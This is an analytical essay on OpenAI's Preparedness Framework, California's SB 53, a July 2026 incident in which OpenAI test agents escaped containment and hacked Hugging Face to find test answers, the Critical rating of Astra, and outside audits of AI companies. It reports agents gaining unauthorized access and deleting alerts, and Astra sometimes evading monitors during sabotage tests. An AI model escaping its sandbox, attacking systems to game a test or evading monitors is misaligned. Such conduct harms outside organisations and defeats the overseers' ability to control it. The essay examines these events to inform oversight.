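The disputed clause is one item in the framework's table of safeguards. It requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for any "large-scale internal deployment", and refers readers to an appendix for details. The clause doesn't mention autonomy. The words OpenAI relies on, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the next column, which describes the risk.

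OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The column of safeguards is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a risk in the column beside it. The only misalignment risk listed there involves a model with long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a deployment could cause the harm. If a model can't act alone for long, harm from that misalignment risk may not be plausible.

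But the critics' reading fits the text better. The long-range autonomy row of a separate table already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model is High in any tracked category. If that row applies only to models with long-range autonomy, as seems likely, the cybersecurity clause would add little unless it also covered models without it.

The appendix named in the clause is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several claims that a company could make to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. On this account, a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, which OpenAI would have to support with evidence, rather than a reason to skip it. The appendix describes its examples as illustrative, so this argument isn't conclusive. But the list suggests that OpenAI could have complied by writing a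 safeguards report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act autonomously for long enough to cause severe harm.

The clause might also not apply if OpenAI's internal use wasn't "large-scale," a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI doesn't seem to have argued this, and it described its system for monitoring that use as large-scale.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI would have had trouble writing such a report. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work.

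The other evidence in the card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. But the simulated networks lacked some of the defenses a real target would have. When the security company Irregular tested the model on harder multistage attacks, the model solved none of them. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

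The concern depends on a model's behavior as well as its autonomy, since an autonomous model that behaves well wouldn't need restraining. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted deceptively but was better at sabotaging AI research than any model it had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do.

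The model probably fell short of OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which is demanding, but OpenAI couldn't demonstrate this. The dispute therefore depends partly on who has to prove what. Suppose OpenAI had written its intended meaning into the framework. It could have done so in either of these ways:

> A. Require safeguards against misalignment if tests show that the model has long-range autonomy.
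>
> B. Require safeguards against misalignment unless tests show that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

The two rules have much the same effect when good tests exist, but without such tests rule A requires nothing and rule B requires the safeguards. OpenAI in effect applied rule A to autonomy, writing that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had it. It did the opposite for hacking ability, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. The two judgments are hard to separate because a model can qualify as High by automating cyberattacks from start to finish, and a model that could do this would be close to having long-range autonomy.

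### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the catastrophic risks it covers include cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement and models that evade their developer's control. The disputed safeguards are closely related to these risks.

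The attorney general enforces the law. Penalties depend on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts, and Nolan reported that they could reach millions of dollars. A fine of that size would be small relative to OpenAI's revenue, but a public finding that the company had broken its own safety policy might still hurt it.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the safeguards in its framework but lets the company choose what they are. This may explain why a later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), still describes the framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement.

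People disagree about how well California can verify compliance with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to do this, so the attorney general will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. A Carnegie Endowment report from November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

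The Codex case partly supports both views. The Midas Project found the problem without an inspector, because OpenAI had published the clause, the High rating and the limits of its monitoring. But settling whether the model had long-range autonomy would require tests that OpenAI itself didn't have.

### Whether California acted

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing laws on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The state doesn't appear to have taken public action on the Midas Project's allegation since then.

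The California Department of Justice has acted on a later incident, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department announced a subpoena in a formal investigation of the attack and added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. It sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on the July attack and alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

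The attack also revived the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that the model involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". The attack involved a different model, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, but it shows that OpenAI had little time to build them if it waited for clear evidence of autonomy.

No court or regulator seems to have ruled on what the clause means. The attorney general's silence is weak evidence either way, since the office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may have thought the case too uncertain, or may still be investigating.

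### A study of what the framework guarantees

If a court adopted the critics' reading, it would still have to decide how firmly the framework bound OpenAI. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework hardly bound the company at all.

Their method comes from the study of *affordances*, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular person. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate refuses entry. The researchers asked whether each provision in OpenAI's text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action. They did this separately for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, because one sentence can affect each differently. The sentence that lets the chief executive decide without the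 advisory group, for instance, allows the executive to bypass risk evaluations and refuses the group any power to block this.

They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it requests some evaluation in three and demands it in none. They conclude that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones.

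The last finding is the most persuasive because it follows from the rules on who decides. The others are weaker. OpenAI removed the "Medium" level because it had no practical effect, and not prohibiting a release isn't the same as encouraging it. Many of the risks the framework leaves out, such as unfair discrimination, are ones a policy on mass casualties was unlikely to cover. The researchers also say one reason the framework demands nothing is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no written policy could demand anything. Their statement that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee relies on a 2024 announcement of the original members, so it may have been out of date. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the study.

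Coggins and colleagues wrote before SB 53 took effect, and the law changes part of their argument. The attorney general can now enforce OpenAI's framework, but only as written, and the framework leaves all final decisions to the chief executive, including whether to accept remaining risks. Under the framework, High models "must" have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define how much is sufficient. If OpenAI's leaders considered the evidence and decided that weak safeguards were enough, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that they had broken the framework. The misalignment clause is unusual because an outsider can check whether the safeguards exist.

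### Vague wording under law

This gives companies an uncomfortable incentive to keep their promises vague. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking one of its more specific promises, and would have had almost no basis for an accusation if OpenAI had promised only to "manage misalignment risk appropriately."

Lawyers already give similar advice about other public statements. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) discuss a suit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, whose executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. The court found that investors couldn't sue over "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel. They could sue over "Level 4", because an industry standard defines the term and the court could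 compare the cars with the definition. Pao and colleagues advise AI companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements and to watch for words such as "all" and "every". Their advice concerns what companies tell investors and customers, but a lawyer reviewing a safety framework could easily give the same advice.

There isn't much evidence yet that liability has made frameworks weaker. xAI dropped its limit on lying six months after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in the law's second month. Both changes are consistent with liability as a cause, but Anthropic cited competition and xAI gave no reason. Google DeepMind removed its "2x" example in September 2025, before the law applied, so at least one company loosened its wording without this pressure. A company can also separate its legal obligations from its ambitions, as Anthropic does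 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This could keep lawyers from weakening the ambitious goals, but it could also leave only the modest ones enforceable.

California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring a minimum level of detail. According to the Carnegie report, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices the state still faces in implementing SB 53. If every developer had to name its tests, its thresholds and the safeguards each threshold triggers, a company would gain less by being vaguer than its rivals. But the state might set those details before anyone knows which tests work, a serious concern when the leading developers can't yet measure autonomy.

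Another approach would be to hold a company to the stricter reasonable reading of an unclear clause until it publishes a correction. Courts often treat ambiguous contracts similarly, interpreting them against the party that wrote them. A company could still choose the weaker rule, but it would have to do so before releasing a model that the stricter one might cover.

OpenAI published its clarification in the system card on the day it released the model. The company deserves credit for pointing out an ambiguity that some readers would otherwise have missed, and for admitting the limits of its monitoring. It also promised in the card to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. That would remove the ambiguity by adopting the weaker of the two readings. If the change counts as material, SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish a justification.

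## OpenAI's Astra model and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical level, a much bigger commitment than the clause people disputed in February. That promise was untested until the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI didn't answer when a reporter asked whether they were Critical. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a different model, Astra, because it might be Critical. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it on September 3.

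### What makes a model Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working code that exploits them. (Such code is called a zero-day exploit because the software's makers have had no days to fix the flaw.) A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened, or well-defended, target given only a broad goal.

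The promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would also have to put safeguards in place, because a separate passage requires ones that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. Without that passage, "specified", read literally, would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written the standard down.

The company hadn't written the standard when it published this version in April 2025. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

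### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had left out some of the safeguards its public models have, to see what the test models were capable of. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. They cooperated without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

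A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's newest public model, also took part. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

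Hugging Face disclosed a security breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and admitted its involvement the next day.

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and conceded that its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also conceded that one of its teams had seen early signs of the problem in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what those signs meant.

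The framework arguably should have helped here even without a Critical rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, so the misalignment clause from the February dispute was relevant again. These agents had also worked for days, so OpenAI could not easily repeat the defense that they lacked long-range autonomy. It could still argue that a test isn't a deployment. If that is right, the clause didn't cover some of the riskiest things OpenAI was doing with its models.

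### Whether the July models were Critical

Several experts told Nolan in July that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition led to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

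Johnston also identified the weakest point in this argument, the words "of all severity levels". The agents had exploited unknown flaws, but perhaps not the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The word "many" is also open to dispute, since the agents broke into only a few companies' systems. So is "critical", since Hugging Face matters a lot to AI developers but isn't critical in the way a power grid is. However, the framework's description of the Critical risk mentions OpenAI's own infrastructure among the targets, and the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

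The critics have a better case under the other half of the definition, which doesn't mention severity or require many targets. The agents had only a test question to answer, and they chose their own targets and worked out how to attack them. OpenAI could still say that the agents' strategy wasn't novel, that the targets weren't hardened, or that the threshold concerns what one model can do, whereas hundreds of agents had pooled their work. The last argument would be unconvincing, because a criminal with access to the model could run hundreds of copies too.

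OpenAI didn't make any of these arguments to Nolan. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. That report came out on August 26, together with an independent one by METR and Redwood Research. But Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

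OpenAI evidently didn't rate the research model Critical, since it later described Astra as the first model to receive that rating. It did quarantine the research model's weights, which may have stopped work on it as effectively as a Critical rating would have. But OpenAI's public summary doesn't show whether the company judged the model to be below the threshold or never made a formal decision. The framework doesn't clearly require OpenAI to disclose this, since the company promises to publish its findings for "major deployments" and never planned to release this model.

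### Astra from August to release

OpenAI handled Astra much more openly. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

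OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

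| Date (2026) | What OpenAI paused or restricted | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
| August 7 | Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products |
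| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which OpenAI restarted |
| September 1 | Advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI said it would limit at launch | Preparations for release, after OpenAI rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Advanced cyber functions, for most users | General release as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives fairly detailed evidence for the rating. It reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

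OpenAI therefore read the definition cautiously, which was sensible, and didn't require proof that Astra could find flaws of every severity in a long list of critical systems. An equally cautious reading might have covered the July research model, although Hugging Face's servers may have been easier to break into than the software in Astra's tests.

The restrictions at release mostly concern hacking. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing an exploit just to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to these functions and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its program for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools.

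OpenAI disclosed an important weakness in that monitoring on the day of the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage, it sometimes succeeded.

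The company also reported more reassuring results from a test modeled on the July attack. The test gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding systems open to tampering. Without the safeguards of the public version, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. It recorded the revision in a dated change log.

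### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Whether it kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect and what counts as development.

If the promise took effect when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, on September 1, it probably required no pause. By then the company had written its new requirements, so it could say it had already "specified" the safeguards. A promise to halt seems to serve little purpose if it takes effect only after the safeguards are ready.

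August 6 is a better starting point, because that is when OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. In February the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out High capability, and by the same logic it should have treated Astra as Critical from that night in August. Some work on Astra still continued. In mid-August OpenAI was describing its stronger security requirements as ones it had "defined and started implementing", and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to meet them.

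OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The promise is meant to prevent dangerous work from going ahead without protection, and OpenAI says it paused the work that lacked protection. Stopping everything would also have stopped the tests that showed how dangerous Astra was, and the company says it moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. But this reading lets OpenAI continue development wherever it judges its controls good enough, and most people who read "halt further development" would expect more than that.

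OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It says it restarted the run only after the new requirements were in place. Outsiders can't check this from what OpenAI published, which doesn't include the full requirements or a record of which workloads had met them.

It is equally unclear how long the episode delayed Astra. The model came out 27 days after the first announcement, but OpenAI hadn't published an earlier release date to compare this with.

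### What the monitoring costs

Before the attack, OpenAI ran its monitors mainly on what it considered its highest-risk work. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

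This is a specific rule with a stated consequence. If it works, a serious problem should lead to a pause within about an hour, whereas in July the agents operated for days. But the company's staff have to follow the rule, and if they didn't, the public would find out only if something else went wrong.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put monitoring at about 20% of compute, and Forlini described it as an additional 20% burden on aspects of training. OpenAI's own estimate is narrower, with monitoring using roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, meaning running a model to produce its outputs. If a training run uses 1,000 chips, half to generate the model's attempts at a task and half to update the model afterwards, monitoring would need about 100 extra chips, or 10% of the run's total. OpenAI adds that the amount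 varies a lot between workloads.

Even 10% is a real expense for a company short of computing power, and it continues as long as the monitoring does. This makes it better evidence of a change in conduct than the cost of investigating the attack. Experts told Forlini that the computing for that investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. But the 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company hasn't published the data behind it.

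### The missing new framework

OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post, the company says more mildly that it will "evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment.

The new version of the framework doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. In early November it wasn't among the latest posts on *Safety*, OpenAI's safety news page. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release, but this isn't a new version of the framework.

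OpenAI's first Critical model arrived before the update that was supposed to precede it. OpenAI had said it expected to make the update, which is weaker than promising it, and there are good reasons not to rush a document like this. But the delay leaves outsiders judging the company by a text it has called inadequate. OpenAI has announced changes to its practice without changing the text. That is more honest than revising the text silently, but it is hard to hold the company to those changes, since a blog post about current practice doesn't commit it to continuing that practice.

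The new version could settle most of the questions Astra raised. It would need to state whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the Critical rules, what work must then stop, and what OpenAI must publish before resuming that work. It should also cover models the company never plans to release, since one of those attacked Hugging Face.

### What caused the slowdown

Outsiders rarely see effects on a company's decisions, such as a pause in training. But the framework was only one of several reasons OpenAI had to slow down in August 2026.

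The attack is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its post on Astra that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards go further than the pause did, but the second gives the attack a much larger role.

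The timing supports the same conclusion. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT最强模型紧急踩刹车，奥特曼：Astra吓到我了* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun deliberately slowing its research to improve security. If he said this during OpenAI's presentation there on August 5, the slowdown had started before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6.

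The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reproduces an article describing lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the August 18 announcement to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. A White House official quoted in the Chinese article said OpenAI voluntarily told the government about Astra's delay. This may have been ordinary good practice or an attempt to avoid compulsory rules.

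Commercial caution may have mattered too. On the day OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra, Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the attack was costing the company millions. A second attack, by a stronger model, would have been far worse for business than a few weeks' delay.

The framework probably had some effect of its own. The best evidence is in the August 18 post. OpenAI had already extended its monitoring to training and tests of its most capable models. After deciding on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. The attack can't fully explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's agents had taken part in the attack and Astra's had not. OpenAI also published its conclusion about Astra within a day. Without a named threshold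 to report against, it could easily have waited until the launch.

But the same framework was in force in May and June, when OpenAI trained the research model that later attacked Hugging Face. It didn't lead the company to monitor the tests in which the attack began. The attack seems to have caused the pause, while the framework helped determine which model got the strictest controls and what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI's internal records might show more, and California has been trying to get some of them.

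### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General announced the state's suit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court has yet tested the suit's allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but may not have direct knowledge.

The California Department of Justice lists two legal grounds on the complaint's title page. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to fix the danger.

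The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. The complaint's introduction doesn't identify the policies. They could include the Preparedness Framework, or they could be unpublished security rules.

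California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, over what period, and in how many tests. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into another company might each count once. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

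Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but didn't include a reply. OpenAI might defend itself by repeating its earlier statements that it had tested and validated the environment the agents escaped from, and that they got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and didn't supervise them properly.

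In August, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its monitors weren't running on these tests and that staff had missed early signs. California may now use this frankness against it, but the state still has to show that these admissions contradict what OpenAI told people beforehand. Assurances such as "robust monitoring" are hard to disprove because they are vague, and OpenAI says it had always concentrated its monitoring on the highest-risk work. An earlier statement that it monitored every test would be much stronger evidence for the state.

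California doesn't list SB 53 among the grounds on the title page or mention it in the introduction. The law could still be relevant, because plaintiffs can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful under the unfair competition statute. But the state hasn't presented this as a case about a broken safety framework.

One possible reason is that SB 53 may no longer enforce the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach but included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could argue that the promise to halt development is one of those practices, so breaking it might damage the company's reputation without violating SB 53. California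 could reply that the Preparedness Framework is also a public statement about safety, and that a company that publishes a promise and doesn't keep it has misled people, whichever document the promise is in. That argument would fit the unfair competition law better than SB 53.

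## Outside review of company safety claims

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's July incident comes from OpenAI, just as most of the results in a system card come from the developer that wrote it. Outside review can show whether such accounts are right. But it can also become symbolic, when the reviewer's name reassures people who never learn what the reviewer examined.

### How audits become rituals

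In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that auditors tended to examine an organization's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, because the systems were easier to check. Audits had spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. An auditor can't easily tell whether a university teaches well, but can check that it has a procedure for reviewing its courses. Organizations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, and the fact that an audit had happened reassured the public. When an audited organization failed anyway, people usually asked for more auditing.

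Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organization might set up an office to satisfy the auditors and otherwise carry on as before, which is another case of decoupling. Or its staff might reshape their work around whatever the auditors could measure. An AI company could do the first by hiring a team to write safety documents that its engineers never read, and the second by training its models to do well on the reviewers' tests.

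### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike Power's book, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measures how often audits fail, in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose the customer.

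The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years at 233 plants, randomly chosen from the 473 in the study. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers went back to measure a random sample of the same smokestacks and drains to help expose false readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

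Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

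The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also had two advantages over outside reviews of AI models. Engineers agree on how to measure dust, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer. The regulator could also punish a plant for a bad reading, while a critical review of an AI model usually has no legal effect.

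### What readers need to know about a review

Readers need to know the terms of a review. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who checked their work.

One study scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and 0.15 on how they were selected and paid. Only three reports gave any information on this last item, all from developers. The seven by outside testers, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero on it. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report on a poor evaluation could score well by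 describing the evaluation's faults.

METR has since become much more forthcoming. The table sets out the terms of three cases from 2026. One is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes another, the investigation of OpenAI's July incident. In the last case, the UK institute did not get to review the model before its release.

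| | METR on Anthropic's Risk Report | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | UK institute and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI | Anthropic decided whether to submit the model, possibly after a request from the White House |
| Who paid | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | No payment, but about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI | The UK government funds the institute |
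| Access | Unpublished evidence and private correspondence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | None before release |
| Who controlled publication | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and did | There was no review to publish |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's assessments of its own models in 2025. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The next round covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

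METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. METR (2026) also pointed to some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the overall danger from the company's models, was more critical. It covered only the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such research was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

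Employees answered a survey question about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

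Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, and then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. Employees might feel some pressure to be more reassuring in a direct conversation, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing.

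A single missing answer matters less than the design of the survey, but readers of the published report could not have discovered that it was missing, so the review added evidence. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

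Months of public use can provide reassurance only after a release. METR published the review on May 8, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out and too late to affect that launch. The review could still improve the next assessment. METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

METR expected only a small change to the report itself. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as written and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey. The second version dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept the criticisms of the survey's design. METR promised a further review if the corrected report differed in any way that affected its opinions. It accepted the report's overall conclusion in both versions, so the disagreement put no pressure on Anthropic to restrict the model.

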